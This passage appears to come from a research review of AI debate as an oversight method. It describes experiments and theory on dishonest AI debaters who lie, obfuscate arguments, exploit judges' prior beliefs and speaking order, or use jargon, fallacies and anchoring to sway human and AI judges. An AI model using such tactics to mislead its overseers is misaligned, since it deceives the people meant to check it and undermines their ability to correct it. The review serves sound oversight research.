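The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it in practice. Training would still have to find such an estimator. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

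### Whether judges recognise a good objection

Once the opponent has shown the flaw, the judge has to recognize it. Irving and colleagues thought that people could sometimes do this without understanding the subject. In their example from category theory, the debaters agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that a functor has only one left adjoint. A judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that there is only one free functor. Irving and colleagues were less sure that judges could do this reliably, and thought someone might be able to slip in a step that only sounds logical.

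Psychology offers some more general support. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved to produce and evaluate arguments in discussion with others. On this view, people are lazy and one-sided when they argue for their own position but more demanding when they assess someone else's. *Mandevillian intelligence*, a paper on how individual failings can benefit a group, cites the theory as a more positive account of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. If each person builds the best case for one side and the others criticise it, the group divides the work sensibly. In AI debate, the AI systems produce the arguments, so people only have to evaluate them, which, on this theory, they are good at.

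The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"? The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but nothing behind it could break the rule.

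*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* brings together three comparisons of people working alone and in groups. The share of correct answers was 9% alone and 70% in groups in one study, 9% and 50% in another, and 20% and 63% in the third. Researchers attributed the improvement to reasoning together, not to imitation or pressure from other members. The size of the gain fits that explanation, because if each of five people has a 10% chance of solving the task, the chance that at least one of them will is 41%. A 70% success rate would mean that groups do more than adopt a solution one member already had.

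These results are good evidence that people can recognise a short, decisive argument. They are weaker evidence about debate, because members of a group usually want the right answer and nobody is rewarded for defending the wrong cards. *Thinking together*, a study of how discussion affects people's ability to recognise fake news, gave its groups accuracy as a common goal. The Wason task also has an answer that anyone can demonstrate in a sentence, unlike an obfuscated argument.

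The judge's information also matters. According to *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, juries and scientific collaborations assume that good arguments are linked to correct answers, "at least when we have all the relevant evidence". Most of the problems in that study gave people everything they needed to solve them, whereas debate is meant for questions on which the judge lacks that information.

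A more damaging criticism is that people scrutinise claims they want to reject much more closely than claims they want to accept. *Due deference to denialism*, a paper on why people reject established science, makes this point, though it accepts that groups can reason better than individuals, but only under some conditions. If the judge wants to believe the liar's claim, the honest objection will get the closer scrutiny. Skill at judging other people's arguments is little help to a judge who has already taken a side. Liu and colleagues and others have since studied this problem in experiments with biased judges.

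Most of the research on groups also used participants from rich, Western, educated societies, so it may not describe judges elsewhere. Judges also differ within a society. When Barnes and Christiano recruited judges through an online platform, many verdicts were poor, partly because of inattention or weak critical reasoning. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so their later debates had careful judges who knew little physics. An ordinary pool of paid raters might not meet that standard.

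Debate depends on people being good at evaluating arguments, whatever the reason. Mercier and Sperber's account of how reasoning evolved could therefore be wrong without weakening the case for debate.

### Whether exposing a trick is as easy as using one

A liar whose mistake has been exposed can still try to confuse or manipulate the judge. Irving and colleagues thought the opponent could usually win by pointing out the attempt. They suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour. They also suggested keeping statements short, because they doubted that a single short sentence could take control of anybody's mind. They saw a difficulty with the rule that refuting one point is enough to win. If a liar makes one moving argument and one weak argument, and the opponent refutes the weak one, the judge may still believe the moving one.

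In the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, the rules strongly affected how hard it was to lie. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and used ambiguous words so that they could settle the meaning later. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination. With AI debaters, the experimenter saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was attacked after it was saved, so a liar must decide on all the details in advance or risk contradictory answers. Dishonest debaters also made several true statements that together gave a false impression, so a new rule let the opponent challenge the impression itself. Pointing out these tricks had not been enough, and lying became harder only because the researchers kept changing the rules.

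Rules of this kind deal with bad arguments, but they may do nothing about manipulation that does not work as an argument. If certain words could disable a person's judgement in the way that a malicious file can crash a computer, the opponent's explanation would come too late. A judge who punishes anyone accused of manipulation also lets a liar win easily by making false accusations. The judge could require the accuser to explain the charge and let the other side answer, but the outcome would then depend again on whether manipulating a judge is easier than exposing the manipulation, which is the question in dispute. Irving and colleagues gave reasons for optimism but no experiment that settles the question.

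A dishonest debater can also win by using up the honest debater's time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes objections that take one statement to raise and several to answer. Suppose each debater has ten statements and each objection takes three to answer. Four objections would then require twelve statements, more than the honest debater has, and a judge who cannot listen any longer may fall back on a first impression.

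A perfectly rational judge would not necessarily do better. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a competitive debate in which each debater wants only to persuade and can say anything without penalty. It proves that in the worst equilibrium, which economists call a babbling equilibrium, the judge makes as many mistakes as one who ignores the debate. If both sides would say whatever wins, their statements tell the judge nothing, and the judge is right to ignore them. The proof doesn't show that every debate ends this way, but it does show why the judge needs something that is harder for a liar to produce, such as a genuine quotation, a step of logic or the pixel that settled the dispute over the cat.

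Heckett and Conitzer suggest another source of information, which is how many examples each side has to choose from. In their example, a politician hears two economists, one of whom has many more historical examples to draw on. The politician may be unable to assess the examples but can set up a game that measures how much choice each economist has. One way is to ask both for an example from a randomly chosen decade. The game helps only if the economist who is right has more examples.

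Sincerity may also help an honest debater. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. Experiments that assign a debater the wrong answer and call this lying may therefore make false claims seem harder to defend than they are, because the debater lacks conviction. A model that sincerely believes something false would not have that handicap.

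### Whether training finds honest play

Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would be honest in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Kovařík and Carey built a simple model to find out when this holds. In the model, the world consists of separate facts, and both debaters know all of them. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing facts, up to a fixed number each. The judge knows in advance how likely each fact is, updates correctly on what the debaters reveal, and can check a fact, so a debater gains nothing by lying about one. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

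Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether all three valves in a factory are closed. Each valve is as likely to be open as closed, and each debater may reveal three facts. Alice says all three are closed, which is true, and Bob says they are not. Before the debate, the judge thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that Alice is right. She reveals the state of each valve in turn, and the judge becomes certain. Bob can reveal irrelevant facts, but he cannot stop her. Kovařík and Carey proved that the debater with the true answer wins in this way whenever each debater can reveal at least as many facts as the answer depends on.

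Now suppose there are ten valves, all closed, and each debater can still present only three facts. Alice shows three closed valves, and Bob again talks about something else. Seven valves remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that all ten are closed at 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. On the model's scale from −1 to 1, Bob scores 0.98 for a false answer and Alice scores −0.98 for a true one. Training on such debates would teach both debaters to answer no.

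The judge in this example never wonders why Bob did not reveal an open valve. Revealing one would have won him the debate, so his failure to do so is strong evidence that none is open. A judge who noticed this would side with Alice. However, the inference is sound only if Bob could have found an open valve had there been one, and when an argument is obfuscated, the judge can't be sure of that.

For some questions, the judge can't infer anything from what the debaters leave out. If the question is whether the number of closed valves is odd, no single valve can settle it. If valves are usually open, the judge will also keep assuming that the remaining valves are open. Each closed valve that a debater reveals then moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, which gives the last speaker a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by reversing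 the order of the speakers. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A small change doesn't show that the debate tracks the truth, though, because in the example with ten valves the order makes no difference and the judge is still wrong.

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not settle on it. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and stop practising how to expose lies, so the first to lie again wins. Training against a collection of earlier opponents can help. The first version of AlphaGo used this method and later versions managed without it, but Go has no judge to mislead. A win-or-lose verdict also gives a debater who is behind a reason to gamble, perhaps by lying. Graded scores would make such gambles less attractive if the gambles usually leave the debater further behind.

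Prover-estimator debate also has a weakness here. It guarantees that for each dishonest prover there is an estimator who can win, but the winning strategy may be different for each prover, so the estimator has to keep adapting as the prover changes during training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a later protocol in which following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, on each question and not only on average. It argues that training towards this kind of equilibrium is much more stable in practice. If so, the protocol would remove one reason for training to go wrong, but it would not improve the judge.

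### Which conditions depend on the judge's psychology

The opponent's ability to find a flaw does not depend on the judge's psychology. Factoring a large number is equally hard whoever is judging, so choosing better judges, or more of them, would not prevent obfuscated arguments. How briefly a debater can show a flaw depends mainly on the structure of the argument, and to some extent on what the judge already knows, because an expert needs fewer steps explained than a layperson does.

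Whether a human judge recognises the flaw depends entirely on the judge's psychology. Resistance to tricks is mostly psychological too, since it depends on patience, attention and susceptibility to manipulation. The babbling equilibrium is an exception, because it can defeat even a perfectly rational judge. Whether the debaters fall into cycles during training depends largely on the algorithm and the rules of the game, but what they learn to do depends on the judge.

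Even the protocols that handle obfuscation best still rely on the judge. In prover-estimator debate, the judge answers only the last and simplest question, and that round counts most toward the score. If the judge has a consistent bias on that question, an estimator who gives the true probability loses to a prover who has predicted the bias.

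## Whether debate corrects what judges already believe

Confirmation bias makes people look for, favour and remember information that supports what they already believe, and give too little weight to information that contradicts it. This bias is hard for debate to correct because, like the prejudice in the theft example, it helps only one debater. If the judge already thinks that masks are useless, the debater who defends them needs good evidence and a way to make the judge take it seriously.

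A judge can hold a prior belief without being biased. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 20% chance before a debate, and the honest debater then produces evidence three times as likely to turn up if the answer is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the judge should raise the chance to 43%. A judge who does so still picks the wrong answer, but has weighed the evidence properly. A judge with confirmation bias might treat the same evidence as only 1.7 times as likely, and stop at 30%. Another might attend mostly to the dishonest debater's arguments and finish below 20%, in which case the debate has entrenched the belief. Experimenters can't tell from a wrong verdict which of these happened, so they also have to record what judges think before the debate.

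The experiments so far differ most in where the judges' beliefs came from, and this may explain much of the disagreement between their results.

### Firm opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied COVID-19 and climate change, two subjects on which many people have strong views. For the COVID-19 experiment, they surveyed 650 people in the United States about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. They defined sceptics as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective, then chose 34 sceptics and 34 people with mainstream views as judges.

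Each judge read a claim, said whether they thought it was true and how confident they were, and then went through three rounds of argument with AI systems. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters. It could cite both reliable and unreliable websites, but the judges could not check them. After the third round, the judges answered again.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. On the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones.

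These figures compare debate with consultancy, not judges' opinions before and after a debate, so the 4.7 points are not the share of sceptics who changed their minds. The larger gain for mainstream judges is also partly due to their poor performance in consultancy. Their odds of a correct verdict were about 30% lower than the sceptics' in consultancy and about 10% higher in debate. If belief made no difference to what debate adds, a contrast this large would still occur by chance about 13% of the time.

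The choice of judges is a bigger problem. All 68 people took part in the consultancy sessions, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which could explain part of debate's advantage.

Grouping people by their general opinions also does not identify who is wrong about a particular claim. One claim, that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks, is true, and someone who distrusts masks might readily accept it. A sceptic who judged it correctly after a debate may therefore have had no mistaken belief to give up.

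The experiment is still the best available evidence on people with firm views, and it gives no sign that debate entrenched the sceptics. But the test was fairly gentle, because the debaters mostly cited conflicting evidence, seldom told stories or tried to build rapport, and had no information about the person judging them.

### Mistaken guesses about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that few people have strong feelings about, including nuclear fusion, black hole images and mirror molecules (mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things). For each topic they wrote one true and one false general statement, and ten pairs of related but more specific statements. Believing the false general statement made the false specific statement in each pair more plausible, so a judge's mistake on the general question was likely to matter in the debate.

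One topic was supersonic aircraft. The true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false claim was that the government funded some exploratory research and gave up when supersonic travel proved unworkable. A person who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will have trouble believing the true claim. In one debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

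Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words and did not know what the judge believed. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, which avoided the practice effects in the COVID-19 experiment. Participants were told not to look anything up.

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
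| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

About 43% of the people in consultancy switched their answer, compared with 25% in debate. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and people followed it to right and wrong answers about equally often. In debate, nearly five people switched to the right answer for every one who switched away from it.

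Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges who began with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the true one. The first group improved more, but it also had more mistakes to correct, and most of its members still chose the wrong answer at the end. Among the people who started with the wrong specific answer, 13 of the 36 with the false general belief switched to the right one, as did 6 of the 18 with the true general belief, about a third in each case. The false belief did not make people noticeably harder to correct, which is encouraging, although the numbers are small. Neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

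Some of the overall gain may be regression to the mean. Across all the human experiments, people were right about 48.5% of the time before they heard any arguments, but the debate group began at 41.3%. When answers are partly guesses, a group that happens to guess badly will tend to do better the next time even if it learns nothing. This could plausibly explain a few of the 16 points, but probably not most of them, because only four people moved from right to wrong and random guessing would have moved more.

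Another weakness is that no subject expert checked the statements. One of the "true" general beliefs was that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Its truth depends on whether a small piece of printed tissue counts as an organ, so a well-informed judge could reasonably have rejected it.

### Whether a correction carries over to other questions

A person can change one answer but keep the belief that led to it. Someone who concedes that the ban on supersonic flights was real might still think that such aircraft never really worked, and make a similar mistake the next time. To test for this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a failed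 test flight.

Before the debate, 50.6% of participants answered the original question correctly. Afterwards, 58.4% answered the related question correctly. This was close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had just seen debated, and Carro and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The evidence for this is thin, because the plausible range for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so guessing could explain it. The difference between the two debate groups could also be anything from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so their similar scores are weak evidence that the benefit is the same.

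People with the false general belief scored 31.3% on the first question and 47.9% on the related one, while those with the true belief slipped slightly, from 73.2% to 70.7%. This suggests that debate may change the underlying belief, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it. The two questions also may not have been equally difficult, so the scores could have changed without any change in belief.

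### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

Judges' confidence is an imperfect guide to which verdicts an overseer should keep, because it can rise without any gain in accuracy. Hearing only one side seems to make people overconfident. In the experiment on unfamiliar science, consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too.

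The COVID-19 experiment supports the same conclusion. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the correct answer, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, which is worse than they would have scored by always answering 50%.

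Carro and colleagues also checked whether filtering verdicts by confidence would improve accuracy. They combined the judges from their main debate experiment with others who had read a debate before discussing it in a group. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, compared with 74% among people who were at least 75% confident and 75% among those at least 85% confident. Confidence is therefore a useful signal after a debate, but the strictest filter removed almost three quarters of the verdicts. Even the judges who passed it were overconfident, since they were at least 85% confident but right only 75% of the time.

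People who were unsure before the debate improved by about 4 points more than people who were sure. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, since it should be strongest in people with settled opinions, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

### Beliefs assigned to AI judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers gave each judge a true or a false general belief in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They told the judge to respond from that point of view, but to revise it if the debate offered strong enough reasons.

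| Judge | Accuracy with the true belief, before and after debate | Accuracy with the false belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were judges, debate moved them further toward the belief they had started with, whether it was true or false. Critics of debate would expect this from a judge with confirmation bias, who hears two arguments and comes away with more reasons for the one it already favoured. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, because gains with the true belief offset losses with the false one. The changes in each group were small enough to be chance when it answered the question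 under debate, but larger when it answered a related question, where accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with the true belief and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% with the false one.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on the same model. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the judge held the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it held the false one. A judge that defers to the consultant will show this pattern, because a consultant who is right half the time pulls accuracy toward 50%. So a protocol can weaken a false belief without helping the judge reason, and such a protocol will weaken true beliefs just as readily.

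An instruction to believe something may have little in common with a human belief. A model with a false belief in its prompt might play a character who holds that belief, and dismiss the honest debater's evidence as the character would. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence scores suggest this. With the false belief, its average confidence fell from 82.8 to 79.9 as its answers became more consistently wrong, whereas a person whose prejudice had been reinforced would normally become more confident. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's two instructions may have conflicted. If so, the differences between models may partly reflect which instruction each one prioritized.

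Models with no assigned belief started with high accuracy, and debate had mixed effects. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges' weakness was the opposite of confirmation bias, because a debater could talk them out of correct answers.

Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges, which they gave the age, education, politics and COVID-19 opinions of real participants. GPT-4o judges with these personas reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The personas probably let the model use more of its own knowledge than the false beliefs in the other experiment did. Those beliefs nearly determined the answer, whereas a persona's distrust of vaccines doesn't settle whether a particular claim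 about droplets is true.

These judges are not good substitutes for people, despite their high accuracy. After debates, they agreed with the human judges on 66.1% of the claims. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree on about 61% even if their mistakes were independent. GPT-4o without a persona was less accurate but agreed with people slightly more often, on 67.9% of the claims. The personas made the model a better judge of COVID-19 claims without making its mistakes more like people's, so they are a poor way to find out how a prejudiced person would respond to a debate.

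In the 78.5% condition, the debaters also knew the judge's persona and could adapt their arguments to it. Accuracy was 77.3% when they did not know it, so knowing the judge's opinions gave the dishonest side no visible advantage. That might change if the debaters could choose which answer to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports that models tended to pick the position that suited the judge's persona over the one they had favoured themselves. If both debaters do that, neither argues against what the judge already believes. Assigning the sides prevents this, but the original rules do not require it.

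### Trust in the system under supervision

A judge may also get a belief from the AI system itself. Someone who has seen a model answer hundreds of hard questions correctly will expect the next answer to be correct too. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to signs that it is wrong. *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, points out that a judge can favor an answer before seeing it. A person checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals can guess what the model will claim, and may already be inclined to accept it.

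Recchia and colleagues first re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions with the help of a chatbot. These people did better than both the chatbot alone and people without it. This suggested that a non-expert could get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it carefully.

The transcripts suggested a less impressive explanation, at least for the questions that tested factual knowledge. Recchia and colleagues proposed that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. People who answered correctly averaged 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and accuracy was highest among people who didn't talk to the chatbot at all.

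A hypothetical example shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the chatbot is right 75% of the time, both overall and on the questions the person can't answer. If the person answers the questions they know and defers to the chatbot on the others, they score 40% + (60% × 75%) = 85%. That is ten points higher than the chatbot's score, even though the person hasn't caught any errors by examining its reasoning. The advantage comes entirely from questions that the person can answer and the chatbot sometimes gets wrong. If a later model can correctly answer every question the person can, this method no longer improves accuracy or provides oversight.

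The turn counts do not prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On a second task, which involved a long story that people did not have time to read, conversation length had no clear relationship to accuracy. People could not know the answer in advance on that task, so the strategy could not have helped. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it.

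Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. In the smaller one, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a very short debate, with one argument for each answer. Those who read the debate were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, so people who read the debate still did no better than if they had always accepted its answer.

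In the main experiment, which did not use debate, 106 freelance workers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer, spent about twenty minutes researching the question online and then gave a final opinion. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The people with this guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than if they had simply accepted GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time.

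The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and so decided it must be right. This reasoning has some merit. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. If research exposed four of the 12 wrong answers and none of the right ones, 36 of the other 44 answers would be correct, and a careful person should become 82% confident in each of them instead of 75%. Confidence would rise on the eight remaining wrong answers but drop to zero on the four exposed ones, so average confidence in the wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 55%.

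In the experiment, people's average confidence in the wrong answers went up, so they seem to have given too much weight to the absence of a contradiction, or to details that happened to support the model. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, since they moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The research questions also helped little. Experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer, and many would have taken far longer than twenty minutes to investigate.

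The problem for these people was that nobody pointed out the evidence against GPT-4's answer, which is the opponent's job in a debate. The experiment is a good reason to have an opponent, but it also shows that the opponent will face a judge who has been told that the other side is usually right.

### What could explain the different results

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This fits most of the results. A person who has never heard of Concorde can change their mind about supersonic flight without giving up anything that matters to them. An AI judge with an assigned belief often already knows the relevant fact but has been told to take a different view. The COVID-19 sceptics may have both lacked information and had reasons to resist it, and debate's measured advantage was smaller for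 them than for mainstream judges.

The suggestion is hard to test with the existing data because the experiments differ in many other ways. The COVID-19 judges could reply to the debaters, while the judges in the science experiment only read a transcript. The debaters were also different models, GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.5 in the other. A fair test would keep these conditions fixed and compare judges who are equally wrong but differ in how much they care about being right.

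An experiment would need roughly 1,600 independent verdicts each for debate and consultancy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.7 points between them. The COVID-19 experiment had about 220 verdicts from sceptics for each, and these were not independent because each person gave several. The science experiment had 45 people with false beliefs, which is enough to detect a large improvement but not to measure its size precisely. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the apparent difference between people with strong and weak beliefs.

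How well debate appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. In the COVID-19 and science experiments, a judge who always trusted the consultant could average no better than 50%. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, where the model defends its own answer, and always trusting it gave 75% accuracy. They knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Debate might not have beaten it in the science experiment either. Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of those questions correctly before any debate, while people judging them reached 57.6%, so they would have done far better by accepting the model's answers.

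That comparison is somewhat unfair, because debate is a safeguard for when nobody knows whether the model is honest, and deferring to a dishonest model is worthless. An experiment could still include both situations. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* proposes giving judges the model's answer first, so that they start with the trust real overseers are likely to have, and then testing whether the protocol helps when that answer is wrong. It also proposes varying how much time or computing power goes into checking. More of either should help a judge who weighs evidence fairly, but it could hurt a judge with confirmation bias, as twenty minutes of online research hurt people who started from GPT-4's mistakes.

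## Whether style, order and emotion can decide a debate

A debater can't control what the judge believed before the debate, but it can present ordinary facts in technical language or play on the judge's fears. Irving and colleagues expected an opponent to defeat such tricks by pointing them out. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University published the most direct test so far of whether stylistic tricks change human verdicts.

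### The same trick on both sides

Liu and colleagues had AI debaters argue over four short detective stories with known solutions. In each, one debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. The honest debater accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, who wears a baggy suit with large pockets and visited a restroom from which the necklace was visible.

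Each debater spoke three times, first to describe the events, then to make its accusation and finally to answer the other side. Both had the same evidence and were told not to invent any. The 369 judges read one debate each, without seeing the original story, and earned a small bonus if they picked the debater who accused the culprit.

Each story had one plain debate. Liu and colleagues then had a language model rewrite one debater's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four tricks. They made two versions for each trick and debater, which gave 64 manipulated debates alongside the four plain ones.

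Having the honest and dishonest debaters use the same trick in matching debates separates the effect of the trick from the effect of being right. If only dishonest debaters had used jargon and they had won, they might have won because of the jargon or because the case against an innocent person was plausible. A judge who responds to the trick will move toward whichever debater uses it, whether or not that debater is right.

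Verdicts moved toward the debater with the trick by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The published rates imply that overall accuracy hardly changed, from 51% in the plain debates to 52% in the manipulated ones. In the manipulated debates, accuracy works out at about 60% when the honest debater used the trick and 43% when the dishonest one did, and these effects cancel out in the overall figure.

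| Trick | What the debater did | Shift toward that debater, in points (95% interval) | Judges who identified that debater as the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Made one early point the standard for judging everything later | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | 32% |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty form of reasoning, such as pretending there are only two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | 24% |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | 28% |
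| Length | Added another reason, with its own facts and explanation | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | 35% |
| All four together | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) | 30% |

No single trick had a statistically significant effect, but the experiment was too small to show that the tricks don't work. Only about 75 people judged debates with each one, and reliably detecting an 8.6-point shift would take roughly 260. The similar estimates also don't show that the tricks are equally powerful.

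The result for length is the hardest to call a bias, because the longer arguments contained a second reason and extra facts, and a judge who gives more weight to two good reasons than to one is reasoning properly. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI systems that argue people out of conspiracy theories, tested shorter arguments. Telling the AI to be concise cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and removed about a third of its claims, without a detectable loss of persuasive power. That suggests length alone does little to persuade people, although no second AI defended the conspiracy in those conversations, only the believers.

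The judges were also close to guessing on these stories, with about 52% accuracy, so style could easily decide the outcome. In the log-odds model, rhetoric that moves an undecided judge by 9 points moves a judge who is 90% sure by only about 3. Rhetoric of this strength should therefore matter less in a debate with decisive evidence.

The 8.6 points may also overstate what an ordinary manipulative argument achieves, because the tricks had already worked on at least one AI judge. Liu and colleagues showed every manipulated debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched toward the debater using the trick and none switched away. Otherwise they generated another version. This filter makes the experiment a little more like training, which also selects arguments by whether they work on a judge, but does so far more thoroughly. However, the debaters were instructed to use the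 tricks and didn't learn them, so the results don't show whether training would discover the same ones.

### The advantage of speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute the first speaker's advantage to speaking order itself. Tricks made a somewhat smaller difference, with judges about 17 points more accurate when the honest debater used a trick than when its opponent did. That is twice the 8.6-point shift because it compares tricks on opposite sides.

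Their design can't establish that, however, because the same debater always went first in a given story, so the effect of order can't be separated from differences between the stories. The honest debater went first in the stories where judges scored 72% and 66%, and second in those where they scored 29% and 51%. If order made no difference and had been assigned to the stories at random, the honest debater would have gone first in both of the two easiest stories one time in six, so coincidence can't be ruled out.

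The AI judges' verdicts are some evidence that the stories don't explain everything. On the plain debates, the AI judges did better on the two stories that people found harder, with 8 correct verdicts out of 12, against 5 out of 12 on the others. They also picked the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, whereas people picked the first speaker 71% of the time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* likewise reports that the second speaker had an advantage when debaters took turns and an AI model judged. People and AI judges may therefore have opposite preferences about order, in which case a correction based on tests with AI judges would be wrong for human judges. Running each story in both orders would show whether the human preference is real.

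Speaking order also complicates the main result. First speakers won 71% of the plain debates, 67% of the debates in which they used a trick, and 50% of the debates in which their opponent used one. In these figures, the tricks helped only the second speaker. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this pattern could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every debater who uses a trick gains 8.6 points.

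### What a live opponent could do about it

The opponent in these debates could not respond to the trick, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative debater's statements and took the other side's from the plain debate. When the manipulative debater used forensic jargon, for instance, the opponent's statements were replies to a version without it. The experiment therefore measures how well a trick works when nobody mentions it, and leaves open whether an opponent who saw it could undo its effect.

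Only 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate could identify the biased debater afterwards. Those judges sided with that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. People may discount a trick once they notice it, which would help an opponent who can point it out. But the judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, and having voted against a debater may have made them readier to call that debater biased.

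Noticing the trick also didn't make judges more accurate. Those who identified the biased debater were right 52% of the time, and those who didn't were right 51% of the time. This makes sense, because half the manipulative debaters were telling the truth. Voting against a debater for using jargon is a mistake if the debater's accusation is correct. The opponent has to show that the trick hides a weak case, which is harder than pointing out the trick.

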